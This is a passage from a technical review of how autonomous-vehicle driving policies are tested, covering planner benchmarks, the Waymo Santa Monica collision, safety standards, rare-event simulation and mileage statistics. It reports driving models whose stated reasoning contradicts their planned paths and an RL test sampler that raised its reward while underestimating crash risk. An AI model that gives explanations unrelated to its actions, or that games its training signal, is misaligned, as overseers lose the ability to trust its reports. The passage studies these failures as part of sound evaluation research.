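The planner closest to the expert's path introduced the most threats. Sun and colleagues rebuilt Poutine because its makers had released no code, and VMA is their own planner. About half of the 65% comes from a category for poor-quality driving, and the threats include risks that might never lead to contact, so the figure is not a crash rate. The collision column is more worrying, because even there the best planner adds a threat in one in eleven scenes.

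Of the scenes with the highest RFS, 40% still contained an added threat. Sun and colleagues divided the 151 scenes into ten groups, so that figure may rest on about six scenes out of 15. A sample that small is enough to show that a high score doesn't rule out a dangerous path, but not to estimate how often the two occur together.

They also make a claim with less support. They argue that a good measure of difficulty should pick out the same hard scenes for different planners. The scenes with added threats overlapped by 73% between Poutine and RAP, compared with 56% for the worst tenth by distance error and 25% for the worst tenth by RFS. But each threat set covers more than half of all scenes, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 40% or more, compared with 10% or less for two random tenths. Relative to chance, distance error is at least as consistent between planners.

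The labels depend on who makes them. The three annotators who were also researchers on the project agreed in 79% of cases. Outside annotators agreed less, apparently because they found it hard to imagine motion from a line drawn on an image. The test misses any risk that the expert also took, because every judgement is relative to the expert's path.

### Stated reasoning and closed-loop results

Some newer planners write out their reasoning before they produce a path, so evaluators can grade the explanation as well as the path. Wagner and colleagues used their dataset KITScenes LongTail, which contains 1,000 scenarios recorded over two years, to test whether the two match. They extracted four steering and acceleration actions from each explanation and compared them with the actions implied by the planned path.

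At least one of the four actions differed in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. This is a strict criterion, and on average 50% to 77% of the actions matched. Alpamayo 2, which planned the best paths of the ten models, matched all four actions in only 14% of scenarios. The disagreement persisted when general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese.

Wagner and colleagues converted each model's stated actions into a path with a simple model of vehicle motion. For eight of the ten models, this path was better than the one the model planned itself. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, whose own paths were better. Deleting the reasoning changed the scores only slightly, and when the researchers made the Alpamayo models' reasoning nonsensical, the paths remained mostly sensible. A correct explanation is therefore poor evidence that the car will do the right thing, so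 a test has to score the path.

For that purpose, Wagner and colleagues designed a multi-maneuver score from 0 to 10. It compares a path with several labelled examples, giving up to 10 for driving like the expert, 7 for the wrong speed, 4 for ignoring the route instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash. Unlike RFS, it gives a crash the lowest score, though a sensible swerve onto the verge could again score badly. Alpamayo 2 averaged 5.06. The expert's own actions scored only 5.93 after the motion model converted them into a path, so the conversion lowers scores considerably.

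The new score had a correlation of 0.59 with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator with five short routes for each of 44 types of scenario. The score therefore accounts for about 35% of the variation in those results, while distance error accounts for a fifth. All the driving came from one policy, SimLingo, so the correlation measures how well the score identifies scenes in which SimLingo does badly, but not whether it would rank different policies correctly.

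Closed-loop tests are better at exposing errors that build up over time, such as AutoVLA's. It hit more simulated pedestrians after training that had improved its open-loop results. But images from the CARLA simulator look unlike real ones, and Xu and colleagues kept WOD-E2E open-loop because realistic camera simulation was too expensive. Closed-loop testing also doesn't make scenarios occur as often as they do in real driving. Bench2Drive gives each of its 44 scenario types the same number of routes, as the invented test set did with cut-ins and debris.

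### Comparison with a reference driver

A failure rate on hard cases also needs a standard for comparison, since some crashes are unavoidable by the time the danger appears. One option is to simulate a human driver in the same situation. Waymo's model, NIEON, represents a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. It estimates when this driver would begin to react, based on how quickly the scene departs from what the driver expects, and then simulates the braking or swerving. Few real drivers are always this attentive, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average motorist. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2022 that, in a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the model would have prevented 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software 75%.

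Waymo used a comparison of this kind after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph by its peer-reviewed model's estimate. The child had minor injuries. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted that the 14 mph figure was hard to verify because Waymo had released no video.

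Even if the figure is right, it measures only the chance of a crash once a conflict has begun. The reference driver takes over at that moment, at whatever speed the car is already doing, so the test ignores how often conflicts arise. A car that crashes half as often per conflict as the reference driver but gets into three times as many conflicts has 50% more crashes.

A rough reconstruction shows how much the approach speed matters. Assume that both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared and that the software reacts in half a second. The reported impact speeds then imply that the child appeared about 7 metres ahead and that the human would have braked a quarter of a second later than the software. With the same distance and reaction times, other approach speeds give:

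| Approach speed | Impact speed, software | Impact speed, attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 23 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops | 9 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops | Stops |

The calculation ignores the child's movement, and the true braking and reaction times are unknown. Still, a human who had slowed to 12 mph would have avoided the child, while the software, driving at 17 mph, hit her despite reacting faster. The table can also be read in Waymo's favour, because a human driving at 25 mph would have hit her without slowing.

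NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation, focuses on the car's approach and whether it "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the hour and the children present. The agency later asked Waymo how its cars detect school zones and groups of children, and how many times each vehicle had driven through a school zone, which would give the exposure.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, confirms the 17 mph figure. The crash happened where the speed limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. NHTSA first said the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB found from video that she got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and crossed in front of that vehicle. The NTSB has not determined a cause. The latest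 news coverage, from November 2026, mentions NHTSA's investigation but reports no outcome.

A reference model could also cover caution if it set its own speed when approaching a possible hazard. Its designers would have to decide how fast a careful person drives past a queue of cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning. Recordings of human drivers show how fast people drive there, but some of them drive too fast to serve as the standard.

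### Coverage, standards and safety cases

Even a perfect score applies only to the scenarios in the test. ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example when a camera works as designed but the software misreads the scene. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Scenario tests help with the known hazardous scenarios, which developers try to make safe by changing the software or restricting where the car drives. Developers must search for the unknown hazardous ones through varied simulation and road driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

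A scenario can remain hazardous long after it becomes known. Road closures for construction are among the first items in Waymo's mining rules, yet in June 2026 Waymo recalled the software in up to 3,871 vehicles because it might allow a car to enter a closed freeway construction zone (NHTSA, 2026).

Coverage is the share of relevant scenarios that a test set includes, and it depends on how finely developers divide those scenarios. If all cut-ins count as one scenario, a single test covers them. If a cut-in is instead described by five quantities, such as the gap and the two speeds, and each takes ten values, there are 100,000 combinations to test. A developer could run all of them in simulation and report complete coverage without ever testing a cut-in by a lorry shedding its load, because a count of completed tests doesn't measure what the list omits. The Good-Turing estimate comes closer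 because it uses unexpected events observed in road driving.

Regulators have written some scenario tests into law. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, defines when a car must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in. If the vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision whenever

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

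with the closing speed $v_{\text{rel}}$ in metres per second. The first term is the distance needed to brake away the closing speed at 6 metres per second squared, divided by that speed, and 0.35 seconds is the allowance for reacting. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second the threshold is 1.18 seconds. The regulation's guidance also describes a competent and careful human driver as a benchmark for which collisions are preventable. Like NIEON, the formula starts from the moment of the cut-in and leaves aside how the car came to be travelling at that speed.

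No list of such formulas could cover city driving, so the newer rules rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, lists what the argument must address but does not set a pass mark. A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems in general combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer, track and road tests, and monitoring of cars in service. The responsible working party approved the draft in January 2026. Scenario tests provide evidence for particular claims in the safety case, and monitoring can show that a claim was wrong.

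School buses show how a simulated test can miss a failure that recurs on the road. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Suppose a revised policy still illegally passes one stopped bus in 2,000. A test with 500 simulated buses would record no failure 78% of the time, but a fleet with 2,000 encounters a week would pass a bus illegally about once a week. Waymo updated its software in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because most of the recorded violations had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since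 March 2026.

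## Estimating the crash probability in simulation

A simulator that draws traffic at random with known probabilities can estimate a policy's failure rate per mile, which a test on chosen scenes cannot. The share of simulated drives that end in a crash estimates the crash probability. If a policy crashes once in a million drives, estimating that probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million drives, by the $1/\sqrt{np}$ rule. Several methods aim for the same accuracy with far fewer drives.

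### The probability to estimate

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, define the target as the probability of a dangerous event in ordinary traffic:

$$p_\gamma = P_0\big(f(X) \le \gamma\big)$$

Here $X$ is everything random about a simulated drive, such as where the other vehicles start and how their drivers behave. The base distribution $P_0$ models how often each combination occurs in ordinary traffic. The function $f$ measures safety, with low values for dangerous drives, and $\gamma$ is a threshold. In the experiments, $f$ is the lowest time to collision (TTC) during the drive, so with $\gamma$ at 0.14 seconds, $p_\gamma$ is the probability that the TTC ever drops to 0.14 seconds or less.

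A graded measure is useful because it ranks the drives that don't crash by how close they came to crashing. But crossing the threshold is not the same as crashing. O'Kelly and colleagues measured TTC from the centre of the car and stopped each simulation on contact. The drives that fell below the smallest thresholds therefore included many sideswipes, in which the other vehicle gets closer to the car's centre than in a frontal or rear-end crash.

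They preferred a probability to a formal proof that the car is safe, since other drivers can crash into any car. A proof would need rules about which crashes are the car's fault. For instance, someone would have to decide in advance whether a car is right to run a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry behind it. Estimating a probability doesn't require assigning blame, but the estimate is only meaningful if $P_0$ resembles real traffic.

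To build $P_0$, O'Kelly and colleagues trained networks to imitate drivers in video recordings of Interstate 80 in California. They then fitted a distribution to the networks' parameters so that the drivers varied between simulations. In each simulation, the car under test drove among five other vehicles on about 2 kilometres of road.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then weights each result by its true relative frequency. If $\mathbb{I}_A(x)$ is 1 when drive $x$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, then

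$$p = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\mathbb{I}_A(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\mathbb{I}_A(x)\,\frac{P_0(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

where $q$ is the distribution that the simulator actually draws from. Multiplying and dividing each term of the first average by $q(x)$ gives the second. The equality holds as long as $q$ gives some probability to every drive that could end in failure.

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the policy crashes in 1% of those cases and in no others. The crash probability $p$ is then one in a million. If the simulator makes the vehicle brake hard in half of all runs, each such run has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About one run in 200 ends in a crash, and 0.005 × 0.0002 gives one in a million again. The variance of a single weighted result is

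$$0.005 \times 0.0002^2 - (10^{-6})^2 \approx 1.99 \times 10^{-10}$$

so the relative error after $n$ runs is $\sqrt{199/n}$, which reaches 10% at about 20,000 runs.

| Share of runs with hard braking | Weight of a crash | Expected crashes in 20,000 runs | Runs needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (natural) | 1 | 0.02 | 100 million |
| Half | 0.0002 | 100 | 20,000 |
| All | 0.0001 | 200 | 9,900 |

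An ideal sampler would draw only drives that end in failure, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal $p$ and a single run would give the exact answer, but building this sampler requires knowing $p$. A sampler that includes hard braking in every run comes closer to the ideal, but would miss any crash that happens without it.

### Learning where to sample

In a realistic simulator, engineers don't know in advance which conditions lead to failure. The cross-entropy method searches for them in rounds. O'Kelly and colleagues applied it as follows:

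1. Draw a few thousand drives from the current sampler, which at first is ordinary traffic, and run the policy in each.
2. Rank the drives by their lowest TTC and keep the most dangerous 1%. The TTC at that cut-off serves as a temporary threshold. If it is already below $\gamma$, use $\gamma$ instead.
3. Weight each of these drives by its natural probability divided by its probability under the current sampler, and adjust the sampler so that it produces drives like them more often.
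4. Repeat with the new sampler, so that the temporary threshold moves towards $\gamma$. Then fix the sampler, draw fresh drives and compute the weighted estimate.

The method is named after the quantity the third step minimises, which measures how poorly the sampler matches the ideal one. In the experiments, the sampler learned to box in the car under test and raised the speed of the vehicles behind it by 20%.

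O'Kelly and colleagues compared the resulting estimates with those from plain simulation for a policy that used a laser scanner. The table gives the estimated events per million drives, with standard errors.

| TTC threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
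| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At 0.14 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate has about 40% of the variance of plain simulation with the same number of runs. At 0.20 seconds, where events are over 100 times more common, the method offers no gain. Across the experiments, it produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain simulation.

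These comparisons leave out the runs used to train the sampler, which for this policy came to 500,000 (100 rounds of 5,000 drives). If the team had used all 600,000 runs for plain simulation, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The method compares better on a second policy, which drove from camera images, because 20 rounds of 1,000 drives were enough to train its sampler. It should also save more runs as failures become rarer, and a failure rate of one in 100,000 is still high compared with that of real crashes.

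Multilevel splitting, an older technique, needs no weights. It divides the path to a crash into levels, such as a TTC of 4, 2 and 1 seconds. The simulator runs many ordinary drives and saves the state of each drive that reaches the first level. It restarts several copies from each saved state, with fresh random behaviour from the other road users, and records the share of copies that reach the second level. It repeats this through the last level, then multiplies the shares together.

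Splitting needs fewer runs for the same reason that temporal difference learning did in the earlier six-step example. That gain depended on starting from dangerous states, and splitting makes this possible by saving those states and starting new runs from them. The error is somewhat larger than in that example because many copies come from the same few drives.

The method depends on levels that lead gradually to the crash. When a child steps out from behind a parked car, the time to collision can drop from infinity to under a second in one step, leaving no intermediate states to copy. Someone has to find a better measure for that scene before using the method, perhaps one that combines the car's speed with its distance to the parked cars.

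### Long scenes with many road users

Importance sampling becomes unstable as the number of random choices grows. The weight of a whole drive is a product with one factor for every choice that a road user makes:

$$W(x) = \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

where $u_k$ is the manoeuvre chosen in state $s_k$. Twenty vehicles that each make ten choices a second for 30 seconds make 6,000 choices. Suppose every choice is between two equally likely manoeuvres, neither of which affects the crash, and the sampler picks one of them 55% of the time instead of 50%. Each choice multiplies the average squared weight by about 1.01. Over 6,000 choices, it grows by a factor of about $10^{26}$.

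A typical drive would then have a weight of about $10^{-13}$, and the average would depend on drives with huge weights. These drives are so rare that nearly every test would miss them and estimate a crash probability close to zero. If the sampler changed only 60 of the choices, the average squared weight would grow by a factor of just 1.8.

O'Kelly and colleagues, whose simulations had about 500 random quantities, kept the weights stable by limiting how far the sampler could move from ordinary traffic. Feng, Yan and colleagues instead changed very few choices in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021). Their background vehicles drive normally nearly all the time, and only selected vehicles at selected moments are more likely to make a dangerous move. They prove that this avoids the growth in variance if a small set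 of choices determines whether the rare event occurs. As evidence that crashes have this property, they point out that 91.5% of American traffic deaths in 2018 occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles. That figure includes crashes in which a car left the road without another vehicle being involved, and changing the behaviour of nearby vehicles does little to reproduce those.

### Dense deep reinforcement learning

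The 2021 method used hand-made rules to determine when a vehicle should make a threatening manoeuvre. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) replaced these rules with a trained network. At each critical moment, a separate formula picks the most threatening vehicle and its most threatening manoeuvre, and the network sets the probability of that manoeuvre between 0.1% and 99.9%. Everything else follows the model of ordinary traffic.

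The training is "dense" because it skips the uncritical moments and connects each critical state directly to the next, an application of Liu and Feng's theorem about discarding normal data. For a policy that drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps. The reward comes directly from the variance of the crash estimate:

$$r(x) = -\,\mathbb{I}_A(x)\, W_{\pi}(x)\, W_{b}(x)$$

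Here $W_\pi$ is the drive's weight under the sampler that the network is learning, and $W_b$ is its weight under the sampler that collects the training data. A drive without a crash gets a reward of zero, and a crash gets a lower reward if its weights are large. Maximising the average reward therefore minimises the variance.

This reward causes a problem if the network collects its own training data, because the network can then raise its average reward by avoiding manoeuvres that lead to heavily weighted crashes, which removes those crashes from the data. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting tests underestimated the true crash probability. They solved the problem by collecting data with a fixed sampler that makes the threatening manoeuvre 1% of the time.

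They counted the tests needed to bring the 90% confidence interval within 30% of the estimate. Plain simulation must produce about 30 crashes to reach this precision.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with the trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
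| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Motorway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400-metre road, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic, but the number of tests needed fell only 2,100-fold because the weights were uneven. The 91,000 tests would contain about 290 crashes, which together give the same accuracy as 30 crashes in plain simulation. These counts also exclude the simulations used for training, which ran on 500 processor cores. Developers can reuse the trained traffic for several policies, since it tested a second driving model about 1,000 times faster than plain simulation without retraining.

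Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain simulations of the 400-metre road to check that both methods gave the same crash rate. At the rate they report, those simulations contained about 37 crashes. That is enough for the check to reveal a large bias, but not one of 10 or 15%, and the check is even weaker for individual crash types.

The last two rows of the table come from tests in which a Lincoln saloon running the open-source driving system Autoware drove among virtual vehicles on test tracks in Michigan. The ratio is far higher than in the simulations, but the traffic was also different. Feng and colleagues expected to need around 10,000 laps with their full traffic model, too many for a university group, so they used a simplified one. Nobody drove the 25 million laps (100 million kilometres) in the comparison. The experiment shows that the method can run with a real car, but its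 crash rate applies only to the simplified traffic.

### Predicting which moments are critical

Methods that change only a few moments need to know which ones matter. Criticality is the probability that a dangerous event follows within a stated time from the present state. In an ideal sampler, the probability of manoeuvre $a$ in state $s$ is

$$q^*(a \mid s) = \frac{P(a \mid s)\; Q(s,a)}{V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \sum_a P(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

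where $Q(s,a)$ is the probability of a crash after that manoeuvre and $V(s)$ is the criticality of the state. Suppose a neighbour cuts in with probability 0.001, which leads to a crash 5% of the time, or brakes hard with probability 0.0001, which leads to one 30% of the time. The criticality is 0.00005 + 0.00003, or 0.00008. The ideal sampler would make the neighbour cut in 62.5% of the time and brake hard the other 37.5%.

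Predicting criticality is a rare-event problem. A predictor's recall is the share of critical states that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged states that are critical. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of training meant to raise both. First, a network learns to score critical states above uncritical ones, and a threshold discards the obviously safe states. A second network then learns from the remaining states, with one branch trained on balanced data and the other on data in its natural proportions. Finally, reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the second network's last layers, using only episodes that end in the critical event.

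They tested the method on two simulated tasks unrelated to driving, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker. Uncritical states outnumbered critical ones in the training data by 12,600 to 1 for the lander and 15,600 to 1 for the walker. If the same ratios hold in use, the reported detection rates imply these numbers of false alarms:

| Task and stage | Critical states found | Uncritical states dismissed | False alarms per correct alarm |
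|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, first | 99.27% | 95.02% | 632 |
| Lander, second | 99.13% | 98.41% | 202 |
| Lander, third | 99.18% | 99.06% | 119 |
| Walker, first | 87.60% | 79.35% | 3,677 |
| Walker, second | 90.12% | 88.72% | 1,953 |
| Walker, third | 93.09% | 91.66% | 1,398 |

The later stages help considerably, but even for the lander, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct at these thresholds. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more critical states.

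False alarms matter less in crash estimation than in driving. A car that braked at every alarm would be undriveable, but in crash estimation a false alarm only makes the sampler change a harmless choice, which adds some noise to the weights. If the sampler raises the probability of a rare manoeuvre to 1%, a single false alarm increases the average squared weight by about 1%. If it raises the probability to 50%, each false alarm doubles the average squared weight, and ten in the same drive multiply it by about 1,000. Missing a critical state does more harm, because the sampler may then never produce the crash that starts there. Feng and colleagues therefore used a measure of criticality designed to overestimate the risk of a crash within the next second.

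### Searching for failures

Many teams look for failures without trying to measure their rate. Adaptive stress testing, which Koren, Alsaif, Lee and Kochenderfer applied to autonomous vehicles in 2018, searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. A learning program controls the disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements and errors in the car's sensors. It receives a reward for causing a collision and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance.

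The crash rate can't be calculated from the most likely path to a crash alone. In a scene with thousands of random choices, any exact sequence of choices is extremely improbable, and the crash rate is the sum of the probabilities of an enormous number of similar sequences. O'Kelly and colleagues object to searches that look for any crash, however unlikely, because they don't estimate likelihoods, so developers can't tell which failure to fix first.

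Feng and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a pure search for crashes, in which a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points whenever the car under test crashed. Ordinary RL made no progress, while the dense version, which discarded 99.3% of the time steps, learned to cause crashes. In one crash, three vehicles surrounded the car. Real drivers would very rarely do this by chance, so a crash rate measured in such traffic would not indicate how often the car would crash on real roads.

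Some search methods are designed to produce realistic scenarios. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) combine RL with a model of how people normally drive to generate scenarios that are both plausible and challenging. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) constructs scenarios backwards from a collision. A failure is more worth fixing if the behaviour in the scenario is plausible, but the number of failures found still depends on how extensive the search was.

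A search can also rank policies. Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024), in *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance*, trained a vehicle to drive as aggressively as possible without causing a collision. They reasoned that it could drive more aggressively around a safer car. In their test, the trained vehicle braked harder in front of a car that kept a minimum gap of 20 metres than in front of an otherwise identical car with a minimum gap of 10 metres. The ranking was correct, but this was an easy case with a known answer. The ranking also does not show how often either car would crash in ordinary traffic.

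### Failures that the sampler misses

The worked example of importance sampling assumed that crashes happen only after hard braking. Suppose a neighbouring vehicle also drifts into the car's lane in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the policy crashes in 10% of those cases. This adds another one in a million to the crash probability, so the true value is two in a million.

A sampler that makes the vehicle ahead brake hard in half of its runs leaves drifting at its natural frequency in the other half. A test of 20,000 runs then has only a 1% chance of including a crash caused by drifting. About 99 tests in 100 would therefore give an estimate of roughly one crash per million encounters, with an apparent error of 10%, when the true rate is twice as high. In the remaining test, a single drifting crash with a weight of 2 would raise the estimate to about 100 per million. The method is unbiased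 because the average over all possible tests is correct, but a developer who runs one test will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

Yang, Bai, Feng and colleagues (2024) produced this failure deliberately in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Samplers of this kind use a surrogate model of the car under test to predict which manoeuvres will endanger the car. The team simulated overtaking manoeuvres with a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car. The sampler undersampled situations that were safe for the surrogate but dangerous for the car, and its estimate did not converge to the crash rate from plain simulation.

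They then combined three surrogates with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles. This gave the correct crash rate for all three cars they tested, with 27 to 36 times fewer runs than plain simulation. Adjusting the mix to each car increased the reduction to 43 to 46 times. But one of the cars was identical to one of the surrogates, and another was a recalibrated version of the same driver model. A commercial system could differ much more from any available surrogate. Since commercial planners fail far less often than standard driver models, a sampler trained on driver models may sample the wrong failures.

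The results of O'Kelly and colleagues may show the same problem. For the camera-based policy, the cross-entropy estimate was below the plain estimate at all four thresholds. At a TTC of 0.24 seconds, for instance, it was 190 ± 31 events per million, compared with 432 ± 90. The four comparisons reuse the same simulations and the standard errors are large, so chance could explain the gap. But a sampler that concentrated on some kinds of failure and undersampled others would also be expected to produce this pattern.

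*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a way to guard against this. Engineers first find the most likely failure in each separate dangerous region, then build a sampler that draws from around all of them. Every new kind of crash that a failure search finds can be added to the sampler. In the example above, a search that found drifting would fix the estimate. But the sampler still leaves out any region the search missed, and the reported error doesn't reflect the omission.

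Developers can test a sampler by planting faults in the policy. For example, they could make it ignore vehicles drifting in from the left, then check whether the estimated crash probability rises by the right amount. Plain simulation can also confirm an estimate while failures are common enough to count, as they often are in early versions of a policy. Neither check covers a type of failure that appears only in the finished version and that nobody thought to plant.

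### Errors in the simulated world

Agreement with plain simulation validates the sampling but not the simulator. Feng and colleagues write that results from their simulated traffic can represent real-world safety because they built it entirely from recorded driving. Whether the results do so depends on how well the recordings cover the rare behaviour that causes crashes.

The 2021 traffic model used 186 million data points, recorded ten times a second on dry motorways in daylight. If each point represents one car, the data cover about 5,200 hours of driving, or roughly 350,000 miles at 67 mph. At the national rate, a car would have about one police-reported crash over that distance. The recordings contain 14,000 lane changes, so a reckless manoeuvre that occurs in one of every 10,000 lane changes would appear only once or twice. The importance weights are calculated as if the model's probabilities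 were exact, even when those probabilities are based on one or two examples.

Simplifications in a simulator can rule out some crashes altogether. The vehicles in both the 2021 and 2023 models never brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can manage in an emergency. Suppose a car follows 15 metres behind another at 67 mph, reacts after one second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the car in front brakes at 4, the gap closes by only 4 metres. If the car in front brakes at 8, the car behind would need a gap of 30 metres to avoid a crash, so it hits the car in front at a closing speed of about 18 mph. The policy would never have this crash in the simulator, however many runs the developers did.

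Feng and colleagues did check the 2021 model against the recordings. After simulating about 20,000 kilometres, they found that its speeds and gaps between vehicles closely matched the real ones, while standard driver models produced unnatural distributions. This is a useful test of ordinary driving, but it puts almost no limit on the error in a crash probability. If $P^*$ is real traffic and $P$ the model, then

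$$|P^*(A) - P(A)| \le \text{TV}(P^*, P)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. Even if an excellent model kept this distance to 1%, an estimated crash probability of one in a million would be compatible with a true one of 1%. A more useful bound compares the failures directly. If no path to a crash is more than three times as likely in real traffic as in the model, the true crash probability is at most three times the model's. But nobody can verify that factor for behaviour that hardly appears in any recording.

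With importance sampling, developers can test how much an uncertain assumption matters without running new simulations, by recomputing the weights of existing runs for a different traffic model. In the braking example, if the vehicle ahead brakes hard in three of every 10,000 real encounters, each crash has a weight of 0.0006 and the estimate rises to three in a million. A developer could report the range of estimates across all plausible braking rates. Reweighting doesn't work for behaviour that the simulator never produces, such as braking harder than 4 metres per second squared.

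The way a test handles the car's sensors can also introduce error into the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues gave the policy rendered camera images, so their estimate includes perception mistakes, at least those that a network makes on rendered images. In the track tests by Feng and colleagues, the car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the measured crash rate could not include crashes caused by a failure to notice another vehicle.

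Leaving out perception errors could mean that the estimate misses most of the crash risk. If a planner with perfect information crashes once in a million encounters, but its cameras also miss a braking vehicle and cause a crash once in 100,000, the true crash probability is 11 times the estimate. Developers can measure how often the perception system misses vehicles in recordings and add errors at that rate to the simulation. The errors also have to last for realistic lengths of time. Losing sight of a vehicle for a tenth of a second is usually harmless, but glare from a low sun may hide it for several seconds. Adding independent errors at each time step would almost never produce such a long gap.

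## What road miles, crashes and near misses can show

Driving on public roads avoids the errors of a traffic model, because the other road users are real and the car has to detect them with its own sensors. But severe crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive for years before it has enough of them to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a failure. If the failure probability is $p$ per mile and the miles are independent, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. We can reject a value of $p$ with 95% confidence once that chance drops to 5%:

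$$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

This is the rule of three: after $n$ miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to road deaths. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles would be enough. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

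A death during the test increases the distance needed. With $k$ deaths, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-np}(np)^i}{i!} = 0.05$$

| Deaths during the test | Value of $np$ needed | Miles needed at 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 964 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.56 billion |

Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it requires observing 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

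Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers is a different test. The upper confidence limit on the fleet's death rate $\lambda$ has to fall below the human rate $H$. If $\lambda$ is really $0.8H$, we would expect this to happen at about

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645}{H-\lambda}\right)^2 \approx \frac{54}{H}$$

which is 5 billion miles. Even then, chance variation would make the fleet fail the test about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, it would need about 11 billion miles.

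A larger improvement is much easier to show. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would average 1.3 deaths in 578 million miles. It would have an 87% chance of two or fewer deaths, which is few enough, according to the table, to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

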